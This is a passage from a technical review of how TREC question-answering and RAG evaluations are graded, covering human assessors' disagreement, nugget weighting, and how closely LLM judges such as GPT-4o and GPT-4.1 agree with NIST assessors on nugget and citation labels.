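Pourpre's tau of 0.88 for 2003 falls within the range for these nine people. The comparison is loose, because Pourpre replaced NIST's matching, whereas the nine people replaced its vital labels. Still, it suggests that a tau just under 0.9 is about what to expect when one reasonable person's judgments of importance replace another's.

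The nine graders made snap judgments without seeing any documents, and NIST's assessors had written the nuggets as notes for themselves, so some of the disagreement may come from unclear wording. But Lin and Demner-Fushman also insist that the NIST assessors' opinions are no more valid than anyone else's, which seems right for a question like "What is vital to know about AARP?"

They adapted the Pyramid method to combine the ten sets of labels, including NIST's, into weights. A nugget's weight is the number of people who called it vital, divided by the highest such number for any nugget on the list. Recall is then the total weight of the nuggets found divided by the total weight of all nuggets on the list.

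For AARP, an American organisation for older people, the four nuggets that NIST had labelled vital received weights of 1.0, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7. The five okay nuggets received 0.2, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0, bringing the total for all nine to 3.9. Suppose one answer says that AARP is the largest seniors' organisation (1.0) and that people can join at 50 (0.9). Another says only that volunteers do most of its work (0.2) and that it spends heavily on research and education (0.1).

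- First answer: recall is 2/4 = 0.50 with vital labels and 1.9/3.9 = 0.49 with weights
- Second answer: recall is 0/4 = 0 with vital labels and 0.3/3.9 = 0.08 with weights

The change matters most for answers like the second one. With the official labels, the median score was zero on 22 of the 50 questions in 2003, 41 of 64 in 2004 and 44 of 75 in 2005. Using votes instead reduced these counts to 17, 23 and 27. Under the official labels, the only vital nugget for the F16 fighter was that the first ones were built in 1974, so an answer that covered everything else about the aircraft would still score zero.

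The weighted rankings also agreed better with each individual's ranking, with an average tau of 0.93 or 0.94 in each year. These figures are slightly inflated because each person's own votes helped set the weights. Adding a second person improved tau significantly. There was no further significant improvement with more people, but the number of zero medians kept falling until there were about five.

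NIST tried the weights alongside its official scores in 2006 and made them official the next year for "Other" questions (Dang, Kelly and Lin, 2007, *Overview of the TREC 2007 Question Answering Track*). These asked for interesting facts about a subject beyond those the test had already requested. The 2006 data, which Dang and Lin analysed, cover 75 such questions and 59 runs. Eight assessors voted, and the one who had written the list voted again later.

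One list, about Prince Edward's wedding, had six nuggets. Its author first labelled two of them vital: the couple's long courtship and the wedding's location in St George's Chapel. The second time, the author labelled only the chapel vital. Another assessor's only vital nugget was that the Queen was delighted with the match. An answer that mentioned only the chapel would have a recall of 0.5 with the author's first labels, 1 with the author's second labels and 0 with the other assessor's.

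Differences this large mostly disappear when scores are averaged over many questions. Dang and Lin compared scores based on one assessor's labels with scores based on the votes. The correlation was 0.987 for the runs' average scores and 0.870 for individual questions. Using the votes also made it easier to tell systems apart. The difference between two runs was statistically significant for 617 of the 1,711 pairs, up from 557 with one assessor's labels.

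Dang and Lin worried that the combined weights describe an average user who doesn't exist, so they also scored each answer separately with each assessor's labels and averaged the scores. The results were almost the same, with a correlation of 0.985 even on individual questions. The separate scores also show how much the assessors differ. For the chapel answer, an average would hide that one person considered it complete and another worthless.

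### Whether an answer contains the fact

Matching nuggets to answers is the task LLM judges most often take over, but this voting did not test how people do it. There is less evidence on matching, and some of it was produced by accident. Ruthven, Azzopardi and colleagues submitted the same 137 answers to TREC in two runs, without realising that the assessors would have to grade them twice (*Intra-Assessor Consistency in Question Answering*, 2007).

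In a study by Ruthven and colleagues, assessors who graded identical text twice credited 13% of the nuggets in one run but not the other, although the totals were similar, at 86 nuggets in the first run and 89 in the second. The researchers also calculated an overlap for each assessor by dividing the number of nuggets credited both times by the number credited at least once. It averaged 0.85 and ranged from 0.61 to 0.95.

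Overlap was 0.97 for questions about evidence that goods were transported between two places, and 0.54 for questions about someone's position on an issue. These figures are rough because there were only six questions of each type. The nuggets that assessors missed on the less consistent questions tended to be more abstract, which fits the idea that opinions are harder to recognise than shipments. *Deconstructing Nuggets* (Lin and Zhang, 2007) also used repeated judgments from the 2006 evaluation to simulate how much assessors' inconsistency changes the scores.

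Marton and Radul did a small check of how well different people agree on matches, grading the best run of 2005 against NIST's nugget lists. NIST had credited 78% of the matches they found, and they found 90% of the matches NIST had credited. On the measure that Ruthven and colleagues used, this is an overlap of about 0.72, lower than the average for one person grading twice. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, because the questions were different and Marton and Radul worked by correcting their program's guesses, which they admit is not how assessors should work. They were also often tempted to add nuggets to the lists.

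Random mistakes in matching largely cancel out over many questions, but a consistently strict or lenient grader shifts every score in the same direction. The second assessors in the 2003 pilot may have done this.

The assessors in these studies answered yes or no, so the studies don't measure how consistently people apply a partial support label. An invented example shows why that label needs its own agreement figure. Two people label 100 nuggets. They agree on 50 as support, 30 as no support and 4 as partial support. On each of the other 16, only one of them chooses partial support. Each person uses partial support 12 times, support 55 times and no support 33 times. They agree on 84% of all the nuggets, but on only 4 of the 12 that each person labels as partial support.

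- Raw agreement = 84 / 100 = 0.84
- Kappa = (0.84 − 0.43) / (1 − 0.43) = 0.72
- F1 for support = 100 / 110 = 0.91
- F1 for no support = 60 / 66 = 0.91
- F1 for partial support = 8 / 24 = 0.33

When one grader chooses partial support, the other agrees only a third of the time, even though their kappa of 0.72 looks respectable. Every disagreement involves this label. A judge that did equally badly on partial support would be no worse than a person, but readers couldn't tell this from the overall figures.

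### One person per answer

Suppose an LLM judge and one person disagree on 20% of yes-or-no labels. Assume for the moment that every label has a right answer and that the two make their mistakes independently. They then disagree whenever exactly one of them is wrong, and very different error rates produce the same result:

| Person's error rate | Judge's error rate | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 20% |
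| 10% | 12.5% | 20% |
| 20% | 0% | 20% |

In the middle row, for example, the person alone is wrong on 0.10 × 0.875 of the nuggets and the judge alone on 0.90 × 0.125, for a total of 0.20. The data would look the same if the judge were perfect and the person made all the errors, or the reverse.

A second human grader would make it possible to estimate how often people mislabel nuggets. If two people have the same error rate, make mistakes independently, and disagree on 18% of these nuggets, each is wrong about 10% of the time (2 × 0.10 × 0.90 = 0.18), and the middle row is the right one. This estimate is rough, because real mistakes aren't independent (some nuggets are hard for everyone) and some nuggets have no clearly correct label. With only one person, even a rough estimate is impossible, and every disagreement counts as the judge's error. This includes cases like the coastal slave forts,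 where neither GPT-4o nor the NIST assessor chose the obvious label.

At TREC, the same assessor writes the nugget list and checks the answers against it, a practice Pradeep and colleagues followed in 2024. This also hides disagreement between human graders. Dang and Lin describe the written nuggets as mainly memory aids, some in shorthand that other people find hard to read. One vital nugget for the Cassini probe was "32 kilograms plutonium powered". The assessor who wrote it presumably knew whether an answer had to give the weight, but anyone else would have to guess. Those guesses never appear in the data because nobody else grades the answers. When researchers then compare an LLM judge with that assessor, only the LLM has to rely on the wording alone.

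There is a reasonable argument for having one assessor per question. Search systems serve individual people, who differ, and Dang and Lin note that researchers in the field generally prefer to keep those differences in the evaluation. One person's consistent view may also be more realistic than a compromise. This argument supports using one assessor's labels to rank systems, and the rankings hold up well when assessors differ, but it doesn't justify treating those labels as the truth about each nugget.

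Pradeep and colleagues say they can rely on earlier findings about nugget evaluation wherever language models don't directly change the method. That is fair for rankings and vital labels, but the older studies provide only weak support for matching. They used yes-or-no decisions, mostly on text copied from documents, while the current method applies three labels to newly written prose.

A test may become less reliable after years of use, even if different annotators' judgments produce similar rankings of systems. *Variations in Relevance Judgments* (2025) found such similar rankings, although new annotators agreed poorly with the original ones about which documents were relevant to a search. The paper raises the possibility that as developers keep improving their systems on the same test, the systems come to fit the original assessors' particular opinions.

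### What "as good as a human" would require

Whether a judge looks as good as a human also depends on how many people produced the reference. Nagl (2026), in *SoK*, a review of how to grade written legal answers, cites a 1968 study in which 17 US law professors marked the same essays without a scoring guide. One professor's marks had a reliability of 0.58, where 1 would mean that the differences between marks came entirely from the essays. The average of all 17 had a reliability of 0.96. A standard formula connects the two figures, with r as the reliability of one grader and k as the number of graders:

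- reliability of the average = k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

With r at 0.58, this gives 0.73 for two graders, 0.87 for five and 0.96 for 17.

A judge whose marks always equaled the average of an unlimited number of such professors would correlate with any one of them at only about 0.76, the square root of 0.58, because each professor's marks are noisy. Two professors would correlate with each other at about 0.58, so a judge that reaches 0.70 against a single professor does better than a second professor would. A judge that reaches 0.70 against the average of the whole panel does slightly worse than a typical professor, who would reach about 0.75. These figures are for overall marks, not nugget labels, but the same problem arises with labels when one study uses a single grader as its reference and another uses a majority vote.

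Nagl found that studies of legal grading use different references and rarely report how well the human graders agreed. Writing a rubric for the specific task and training graders to use it improves agreement, but graders still differ in severity and read the same criteria differently.

A fair comparison would give the judge and at least two people the same answers, nuggets and written instructions. All would label independently, and none of the people would have written the nuggets. Researchers would calculate the same agreement measure, for each label separately, between the two people and between the judge and each person. If the two people reach a kappa of 0.60 and the judge reaches 0.58 with one and 0.61 with the other, the judge agrees with people about as well as they agree with each other. If the two people reach 0.85, the same judge agrees with them clearly less than they agree with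 each other. With a larger panel, each person should be compared with the majority of the others, because including their own vote would raise their score.

*HealthBench*, a test of medical conversations that OpenAI released in 2025, comes close to this design. Physicians and GPT-4.1 judged whether answers met criteria from the same set of 34, and OpenAI scored both the model and each physician on agreement with physicians' labels. GPT-4.1's macro F1 of 0.71 is hard to interpret without the physicians' scores. The model did better than the average physician on five of the seven themes and was in the upper half on six. This is good evidence that GPT-4.1 could replace a typical physician in grading these criteria. It is weaker evidence for nuggets with three labels, since each criterion was either met or not.

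Having several people grade everything is expensive, but NIST has done it. NIST's *Judging Answer Strings* describes how, for short factual questions in an early TREC, three assessors judged each question independently and an adjudicator examined every answer on which they disagreed. The majority opinion usually stood, and NIST kept the separate judgments to measure how the differences affected final scores. A research group could do the same for a sample of nuggets and leave the rest to the language-model judge. The sample should come from many questions, because nuggets on the same list share an author and often the same ambiguities.

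Even if a language-model judge agreed with human graders as often as they agree with one another, it wouldn't be interchangeable with them for every purpose. Suppose a person and a judge each mislabel 10% of nuggets, but the person's mistakes are random and the judge's all favour one system. Both could agree equally often with a third grader. Averaging over hundreds of questions would remove most of the effect of the person's mistakes on the ranking of systems, but it wouldn't reduce the judge's bias.

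## Parallel grading by NIST assessors and language models

To find out whether a judge's errors are random or biased, researchers need many answers labelled by both a person and the judge. The TREC evaluations of 2024 and 2025 supplied them.

### The 2024 comparison

NIST lacked the resources to grade all 146 runs it received in 2024, so its assessors graded up to two top-priority runs from each group in each of two tasks, for a total of 45. In 31 of these, the system did its own searching, and in the other 14 it wrote answers from a list of 100 passages that the organisers supplied. Pradeep and colleagues analysed the 56 topics for which the assessors finished all 45 runs. At about 14 nuggets per topic, that comes to roughly 35,000 human labels.

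For 36 topics, the assessors edited a draft of 30 nuggets from GPT-4o, which gave no indication of importance. They added, deleted and merged nuggets while consulting the relevant documents. This took about an hour per topic, so they were probably doing more than approving the draft. For each of the other 20 topics, they wrote up to 20 nuggets from scratch, which took about two and a half hours. In both cases, they then labelled the answers without seeing any model output.

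GPT-4o graded the same answers in two ways. In the fully automatic version, it used its own nuggets. In the other, it used the assessors' nuggets and only assigned the labels.

On the strict vital score, the run-level tau between fully automatic and human grading was 0.887 for topics with post-edited nuggets and 0.727 for topics with manual nuggets. The 45 runs form 990 pairs. Ignoring ties, the two gradings ordered about 56 of those pairs differently with post-edited nuggets and about 135 with manual nuggets.

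Part of that drop comes from having fewer topics. When Pradeep and colleagues recalculated the first figure with only 20 of the post-edited topics, it fell to 0.826. They suggest that the rest could come from the lists. An assessor who starts from a model's draft will probably finish with something close to what a model would write, so some of the agreement results from using the draft. So 0.727 is the fairer estimate of how well full automation matches people working on their own, although it is rough because it covers only 20 topics. It is also below the lowest tau (0.84) among the nine people who relabelled the older TREC nuggets, though relabelling changed much less of the procedure and those comparisons covered at least 50 questions.

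Agreement was much weaker within single topics. Pradeep and colleagues ranked the 45 runs separately on each post-edited topic and averaged the resulting taus. With full automation, the average was 0.490, so the two gradings put about one pair of runs in four in opposite order. When GPT-4o only assigned the labels, the average rose to 0.662, or about one pair in six. When every answer to every topic was treated as a separate observation, agreement rose from 0.328 with full automation to 0.599 with only the labels automated. The manual topics showed a similar pattern.

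Much of the disagreement about individual answers therefore came from what was on the nugget list, and assessors can remove that part by spending an hour on each topic, without reading every answer. Even so, 0.662 is not high. The post-edited lists averaged between eight and nine vital nuggets, so changing one label can move an answer's strict score by about 0.12. Pradeep and colleagues call the fully automatic version inadequate for debugging individual answers.

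### How averaging hides the errors

A tau of 0.887 for runs and 0.490 for topics can come from the same labels. Take three runs, X, Y and Z, and a person who gives them 0.6, 0.5 and 0.4 on every topic. The judge gives these scores:

| | Run X | Run Y | Run Z | Tau with the person |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic 1 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.33 |
| Topic 2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.5 | −0.33 |
| Topic 3 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 1.00 |
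| Topic 4 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.33 |
| Average score | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 1.00 |

Eleven of the judge's twelve scores are wrong, and it ranks the best run last on topic 2. The four per-topic taus average 0.33. But each run's errors add up to zero, so the run averages are correct and the run-level tau is 1.

Real errors don't cancel this neatly, but they do shrink. If a judge is typically off by 0.20 on one topic, and its errors on different topics are independent, the typical error in a run's average is 0.20 divided by the square root of the number of topics:

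- 20 topics: 0.20 / √20 = 0.045
- 36 topics: 0.20 / √36 = 0.033
- 301 topics: 0.20 / √301 = 0.012

If a strict judge takes 0.09 off every score, each run's average will be 0.09 too low, however many topics there are. The ranking of the runs doesn't change, so tau doesn't reveal the error.

### GPT-4o's labels in 2024

The labels show that GPT-4o did have a consistent tendency of this sort. These are the shares of each label when the assessors and GPT-4o used the same lists:

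| List and grader | Support | Partial support | No support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Post-edited nuggets, NIST | 35.6% | 6.6% | 57.9% |
| Post-edited nuggets, GPT-4o | 27.2% | 18.7% | 54.1% |
| Manual nuggets, NIST | 33.6% | 3.5% | 62.9% |
| Manual nuggets, GPT-4o | 24.6% | 17.6% | 57.8% |

GPT-4o assigned full support less often than the assessors did on both kinds of list, but it also assigned no support less often. It used the middle label nearly three times as often as the assessors on one kind of list and five times as often on the other. Pradeep and colleagues conclude that the model was stricter than the assessors, which is right about full support. On the post-edited nuggets, however, GPT-4o gave at least some credit 45.9% of the time, compared with 42.2% for the assessors.

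Whether GPT-4o looks strict therefore depends on what the score does with partial support. For the post-edited nuggets:

- Strict, NIST: 35.6
- Strict, GPT-4o: 27.2, a gap of 8.4 points
- Half-credit, NIST: 35.6 + 6.6 / 2 = 38.9
- Half-credit, GPT-4o: 27.2 + 18.7 / 2 = 36.6, a gap of about 2.4 points

On the manual nuggets, the gap shrinks from 9.0 points to about 2.0. These figures are calculated from pooled percentages and are not official TREC scores. They mix vital and okay nuggets and give more weight to topics with long nugget lists, whereas TREC scores each topic separately and then averages the scores.

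A smaller gap in the total also doesn't mean that GPT-4o and the assessors agreed on more nuggets. Pradeep and colleagues cross-tabulated the two sets of labels. On the post-edited nuggets, both graders chose support for 23.8% of the labels and no support for 47.6%. Combined with the shares in the table, these figures allow some further arithmetic:

- When GPT-4o chose support, the assessor did too in seven cases out of eight (23.8 / 27.2).
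- When the assessor chose support, GPT-4o agreed in only two cases out of three (23.8 / 35.6).
- F1 is 0.76 for support and 0.85 for no support.
- F1 for partial support is at most 0.52, and it would reach that only if GPT-4o had also chosen partial support every time an assessor did. Pradeep and colleagues describe the actual overlap as small.
- Cohen's kappa is somewhere between 0.51 and 0.62, depending on that overlap.

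For the manual nuggets, F1 for partial support is at most 0.33, so a partial-support label from GPT-4o was a poor guide to the assessor's judgment. Its full-support labels were fairly reliable.

The same figures help with the choice between strict and half-credit scoring. Strict scoring depends only on whether a label is support, and the two graders disagreed about that on 15.2% of the post-edited labels. They disagreed about whether a nugget deserved any credit on 16.8%, so neither distinction was clearly easier to make. On full support, the assessor was the more generous grader in 11.8 of the 15.2 points. On whether to give any credit, GPT-4o was more generous in 10.3 points and the assessor in 6.5. Half-credit scoring lets these opposite tendencies offset each other, which brings the totals closer together but doesn't make the individual labels more reliable.

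Pradeep and colleagues caution that another model or prompt might behave differently, and that they don't know how much two assessors would have differed on the same nuggets. A second assessor might also have agreed with only two thirds of the first one's support labels, though that seems low for people who had the same documents.

### The reversal in 2025

In 2025, NIST assessors and GPT-4.1 both labelled the answers of 20 runs to 22 narratives, using the same post-edited nuggets. According to the scores in the *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track*, all 20 runs scored higher with GPT-4.1's labels, and the average rise in the strict vital score was about 0.09. A year earlier, by contrast, GPT-4o had given full support less often than the assessors.

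The organisers also graded these runs with automatic nugget lists, drawn either from documents that NIST assessors had judged relevant or from documents that models had. The table shows all four strict vital scores for five of the runs:

| Run | Post-edited list, NIST labels | Post-edited list, GPT-4.1 labels | Automatic list, NIST's documents | Fully automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kun-Third | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.49 | 0.43 |
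| LAS-agentic-RAG-agent | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.53 | 0.41 |
| uema2lab_base | 0.27 | 0.31 | 0.38 | 0.36 |
| genSubQ_merge | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.23 |
| no-llm-refined | 0.06 | 0.12 | 0.16 | 0.14 |

LAS-agentic-RAG-agent tied for the year's top score on the post-edited lists when GPT-4.1 assigned the labels. NIST's assessors ranked Kun-Third first, but it came second among these 20 runs with GPT-4.1's labels.

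For the top two runs, the fully automatic score is closer to the assessors' score than the score from GPT-4.1's labels on the post-edited list is. This looks like luck, because a model's overly generous labeling can offset the effect of a list that is harder to satisfy. Across all the runs, the fully automatic scores agreed least well with the assessors' ranking. Agreement improved when people chose the documents, and improved again when they also corrected the nuggets.

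Results for sub-narrative coverage were less predictable. Run-level agreement with human grading was lower when GPT-4.1 used the post-edited nuggets than when it used automatic nuggets from NIST's documents. One mistaken support label is enough to mark a whole subtopic as covered, so a few errors by a lenient judge can change this measure a lot. This may explain the lower agreement, but the organisers did not test it.

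The change of model is the obvious explanation for the reversal in strictness, but a good deal else changed between the two years:

- Narratives replaced short search queries, but answers still had to fit into 400 words.
- Four models drafted the nuggets instead of one, and assessors could break complex ones into smaller units.
- Different systems wrote the answers, many of them with newer models.
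- The 2024 comparison covers 45 runs and 36 post-edited topics, against 20 runs and 22 narratives in 2025.
- The human standard may have moved, since nothing guarantees that the assessors were equally strict in both years.

The evidence also differs by year, with label shares over all nuggets for 2024 and average scores on vital nuggets for 2025. Without label shares for 2025, nobody can repeat the half-credit calculation or tell whether GPT-4.1 assigned the partial-support label less often than GPT-4o had.

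The narratives might have caused the reversal. An answer that must cover athletes' pay, inclusion, equipment and training in 400 words can give each only a sentence or so. A model might accept a brief mention as full support where a person wants the complete fact. It is equally possible that the smaller nuggets were easier for a model to find.

Swapping the two judges could settle much of this with little new work, because the human labels for both years already exist. GPT-4.1 would label the 2024 answers and GPT-4o the 2025 answers. If GPT-4.1 scored higher than the assessors in both years and GPT-4o lower, the model would be the main cause. If each judge scored higher than the assessors in one year and lower in the other, the cause would be the questions, the nuggets or the assessors.

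For now, a correction worked out in one year can't be carried over to the next. In the 2024 labels, the model assigned full support too rarely, but a developer who raised the 2025 strict scores to compensate would have made the error larger. Even a correction from the right year would be imprecise. The rise under GPT-4.1 ranged from 0.03 for genSubQ_merge to 0.16 for LAS-agentic-RAG-selector, so subtracting 0.09 from every score would leave some runs too high and others too low.

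### RAGTIME 2025

RAGTIME, another TREC track, asks systems for reports based on news articles in Arabic, Chinese, English and Russian. Its parallel grading used a different method and model. NIST assessors wrote about 16 nugget questions per report request and checked the short reports against them. Auto-ARGUE, running on Llama 3 70B, graded the same reports with the same questions.

Agreement was weaker than in either year of the RAG track. Lawrie and colleagues report a run-level tau of 0.549 for nugget coverage, 0.663 for sentence support (the share of a report's sentences that their citations back up), and 0.622 for F1, which combines the two. They also calculated a version of tau that discounts swaps between runs with nearly equal scores. For coverage, this version was lower, at 0.417, which suggests that the disagreements were not mostly near-ties.

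The absolute scores were even further apart, with automatic coverage typically at least twice the human figure. The run extractive_rag scored 0.50 with Auto-ARGUE and 0.23 with the assessors. The run with the highest automatic coverage, also about 0.50, scored 0.18 with the assessors, below 14 other runs.

Coverage in RAGTIME also depends on the citations, which the assessors judged much more strictly than Auto-ARGUE did, so the coverage scores don't show that Llama found twice as many nuggets as people did. The assessors' coverage ranking agreed better with Auto-ARGUE's F1 (0.704) than with its coverage score (0.549), which makes sense if the human coverage scores depend heavily on whether the assessors accepted the citations.

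The human scores also include labels from GPT-5 Mini. Because of an error in assigning the work, the assessors never saw 7,961 of the 25,032 pairs of sentences and cited documents, so GPT-5 Mini labeled those instead. Lawrie and colleagues recalculated the scores twice, once assuming that all the citations the assessors missed were good and once assuming that all were bad. The coverage ranking with GPT-5 Mini's labels was almost identical to the ranking that assumed they were bad (tau 0.998) and less similar to the one that assumed they were good (0.818). They take this as a sign that GPT-5 Mini was very strict. If so, the human coverage scores are probably somewhat too low, and part of the gap with Auto-ARGUE comes from differences between two models' labels.

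Auto-ARGUE's coverage rankings for the short and long reports had a tau of 0.583. Some systems may be better at one length than the other, but Lawrie and colleagues point out that this tau is close to the one between Auto-ARGUE and the assessors on short reports, so noise in the grader could also explain why the rankings differ. Human grading of the long reports would have cost too much, and without it the data can't show which explanation is right.

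### One judge and two lists in 2026

The first results from TREC 2026 show how much the nugget list alone can change a score. The organisers graded answers to 25 narratives twice, once with nuggets written by people and once with automatic ones. Zendel, Ran and colleagues (2026) report in *RMIT-ADM+S at TREC RAG 2026* that GPT-6.1 Sol assigned the labels both times. The median strict vital score across the track was 0.488 with the manual nuggets and 0.155 with the automatic ones.

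| Run | Manual list | Automatic list |
|---|---|---|
| brief-hybrid | 0.691 | 0.644 |
| facets | 0.627 | 0.390 |
| owa-glm5 | 0.550 | 0.288 |
| facetrag | 0.460 | 0.139 |
| DMLabRAGMerge | 0.461 | 0.077 |

The last run comes from another group. In *DM-Lab at TREC 2026 RAG*, Irankhah, Ramachandran and colleagues (2026) attribute its drop to the difference between human and automatic nugget assignment. But if GPT-6.1 Sol assigned the labels in both cases, as Zendel and colleagues describe, the drop must come from the nugget lists.

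Results from earlier years gave no basis for predicting the size of this drop, or even its direction. In 2024, GPT-4o judged 27.0% of the nuggets on its own lists fully supported, and 27.2% of those on the post-edited lists for the same topics. In 2025, GPT-4.1 scored most runs higher with automatic nuggets from NIST's documents than with the post-edited ones.

The ranking changed far less than the scores between the manual and automatic lists. Of the seven runs that Zendel and colleagues submitted, the same four ranked highest with both lists, and the other three kept their order. The automatic list also spread the systems further apart, with a difference of 0.505 between brief-hybrid and facetrag compared with 0.231 on the manual list, so a list can distinguish systems well even if its scores are very low.

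In the manual lists, two of the 25 narratives had no vital nuggets, so every run scored zero on them and the highest possible average was 0.92 rather than 1.00. This affected all systems equally and did not change their ranking.

### Using the scores

Parallel grading gives good support for using model labels to rank systems that differ clearly. The 20 runs of 2025 form 190 pairs, and the assessors' scores differed by more than 0.06 in 113 of them. GPT-4.1's labels put all 113 in the same order as the assessors' labels did. Of the 77 closer pairs, the two gradings gave opposite orders for 14, and five were tied in one grading or the other. Tau across all the pairs was about 0.83. These counts use scores rounded to two decimals. The 0.06 threshold was chosen by looking at where the reversals stopped, so another set of runs would have a different one.

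Developers often need to compare close variants of one system, and a high tau across all runs is little evidence that a judge can rank those variants correctly. The four leading runs from Zendel and colleagues are variants that differ in how they plan, search and revise, and one cost nearly twice as much per report as another. A significance test on the per-topic scores found no significant difference among the four on any of the six official coverage measures. Noise would therefore mostly determine which run had the highest average, whether assessors or a language model assigned the labels.

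The studies don't justify treating the scores as absolute. A company that required a strict vital score of 0.45 before releasing a system would have accepted LAS-agentic-RAG-agent on GPT-4.1's labels but rejected it on the assessors' labels. Comparing this year's score with last year's is also unreliable unless the questions, nuggets and judge are all the same, so a developer measuring progress should regrade the old answers along with the new ones.

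The score of a single answer is at best a reason to look at that answer more closely. On a 2026 narrative about rules for the use of AI in hiring, two of the runs from Zendel and colleagues scored 1.0 and owa-glm5 scored 0. The log showed that owa-glm5 had written a 922-word draft and then, when told to add a citation to the first sentence, had returned only that sentence, which replaced the whole report. The zero was correct and exposed a real fault, but anyone who opened the 21-word answer would have seen the problem immediately. A difference between 0.4 and 0.6 on one topic is much harder to interpret, because two changed labels can produce it, and someone has to read the answer to find out whether those labels were right.

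## Citation support, and humans who see the judge's label first

A nugget score doesn't measure citation accuracy, so an answer can cover every vital fact and still cite the wrong page for each one. TREC therefore grades citations separately. The grader reads one sentence of the answer and a passage it cites, and decides whether the passage supports the sentence. The grader uses the same three labels as in nugget assignment but doesn't need a list of expected facts.

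Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, define them roughly as follows:

- Full support: the passage backs everything in the sentence.
- Partial support: the passage backs some of the sentence but not the rest.
- No support: the passage backs none of it. A sentence without a citation gets this label automatically.

The grader is supposed to judge only whether the cited passage supports the sentence, not whether the sentence is true. A correct sentence with the wrong citation gets no support, and a false one gets full support if the cited passage contains the same error.

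One of the 2024 questions was how Taylor Swift's age affects her relationships. An answer stated that maturity had made her less naive and more discerning about partners, and cited a passage in which a source called her "way less naive". GPT-4o labeled this partial support, while a NIST assessor labeled it no support. GPT-4o seems right by the definitions, since the passage supports the claim that she is less naive.

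To score an answer, count full support as 1, partial support as 0.5 and no support as 0:

- weighted precision = sum of the values / number of citations judged
- weighted recall = sum of the values / number of sentences

Suppose an answer has three sentences. The first cites a passage that partly supports it, the second cites one that fully supports it, and the third has no citation.

- Weighted precision = (0.5 + 1) / 2 = 0.75
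- Weighted recall = (0.5 + 1) / 3 = 0.50

Recall penalises missing citations. Precision is meant to penalise excessive ones, but it couldn't at TREC, where systems could cite up to 20 passages per sentence. NIST only had the resources to check the first, so further citations were not penalised. The two scores are also identical whenever every sentence has a citation.

### Grading with and without GPT-4o's label

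The assessors checked citations in 45 runs on 36 topics. For 22 topics, with 6,742 sentence-passage pairs, they labeled each pair without seeing GPT-4o's label. For the other 14, with 4,165 pairs, they saw GPT-4o's label first and could keep or change it.

The assessors and GPT-4o chose the same label for 56% of pairs in the first condition and 72% in the second. Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Support for the TREC 2024 RAG Track*, a shorter account of the same experiment, print the full cross-tabulations. From these, kappa comes to about 0.33 without the label and 0.57 with it. Agreement also depended heavily on which label GPT-4o had chosen:

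| GPT-4o's label | Assessor agreed, from scratch | Assessor agreed, after seeing the label |
|---|---|---|
| Full support | 66% | 76% |
| Partial support | 33% | 59% |
| No support | 76% | 84% |

When the assessors worked from scratch, GPT-4o gave a higher label than they did in 31% of pairs and a lower one in 13%. The most common disagreement, at 15% of all pairs, was partial support from GPT-4o and no support from the assessor. In nugget assignment that same year, GPT-4o gave full support less often than the assessors did, so a model can evidently be strict in one grading task and lenient in another, even when the labels have the same names.

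Showing assessors the label first did not reduce the largest disagreements, in which one grader chose full support and the other no support. These made up 7.4% of pairs when assessors graded from scratch and 7.6% when they saw the label. Agreement improved only because one-step disagreements fell from 36.6% to 20.4%. Thakur and colleagues observe that the assessors tended to go along with GPT-4o unless it had made an obvious mistake.

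Agreement on the ranking of runs was lower with post-editing, where humans saw the judge's label first. For weighted precision, run-level tau was 0.884 when humans labelled from scratch and 0.792 when they saw the label. Average per-topic tau rose slightly, from 0.596 to 0.629. The smaller number of topics may explain the run-level drop.

### A second look at the disagreements

Thakur and colleagues then sampled about 15 disagreements per topic, 537 in total, and had another person grade them from scratch. Llama 3.1 405B also graded them, using the same prompt as GPT-4o.

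| | Agreed with GPT-4o | Agreed with NIST assessor |
|---|---|---|
| New person, from-scratch topics | 51% (kappa 0.29) | 31% (kappa −0.03) |
| New person, post-edited topics | 52% (kappa 0.27) | 37% (kappa 0.07) |
| Llama, from-scratch topics | kappa 0.60 | kappa −0.20 |
| Llama, post-edited topics | kappa 0.46 | kappa −0.06 |

The kappas look very poor partly because of the sampling. The sample included only pairs on which GPT-4o and the assessor had disagreed, so agreeing with one meant disagreeing with the other. These kappas aren't comparable with kappas for a whole set of answers.

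Thakur and colleagues conclude that LLM judges can be a reliable alternative to human assessors for grading citations. The result suggests that many of the disagreements were the assessors' mistakes. In one case, an answer stated that Swift and Joe Jonas were both 19 when they dated. The cited passage gave those ages, but the assessor chose "no support". Assessors sometimes overlooked a statement in the middle or at the end of a passage. They also occasionally chose "full support" when the passage contained nothing relevant, possibly because they remembered the fact from elsewhere.

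GPT-4o made different mistakes. It treated police and security specialists as the same thing, ignored the ends of sentences, and gave partial support to passages that only shared a theme with the sentence.

But the new grader was only one person, with tendencies of their own. This grader chose full support for half of the sample, whereas GPT-4o and Llama each chose partial support for about half, and the assessors chose no support for 47%. Llama's agreement with GPT-4o adds little evidence, because two language models can easily share biases.

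The sample also left out every pair on which the assessor and GPT-4o had agreed. This is a serious gap for the post-edited topics, because if an assessor accepted a wrong label from GPT-4o, the pair counted as an agreement and nobody rechecked it.

### GPT-OSS 120B in 2025

The following year, NIST assessors and OpenAI's GPT-OSS 120B graded citations for 17 narratives, this time without a post-editing condition. The *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* reports high run-level agreement and calls the model a reliable surrogate for ranking runs.

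The scores themselves were much less alike. GPT-OSS gave nearly every run a higher weighted precision than the assessors did, by about 0.14 on average. The difference ranged from 0.04 for the run nugget-generation to 0.31 for lg_nt_q4d12l3_c, which rose from around 20th place to sixth. By contrast, Lawrie and colleagues suspected GPT-5 Mini of being very strict about citations.

Citation scores and nugget scores can also rank the same runs in nearly opposite orders:

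| Run | Weighted precision, NIST | Weighted precision, GPT-OSS | Strict vital score, NIST |
|---|---|---|---|
| no-llm-refined | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.06 |
| IDACCS-hybrid-gpt4-1 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 0.19 |
| auto_plan | 0.45 | 0.68 | 0.29 |
| Kun-Third | 0.36 | 0.50 | 0.39 |
| KG-AG-1 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.26 |

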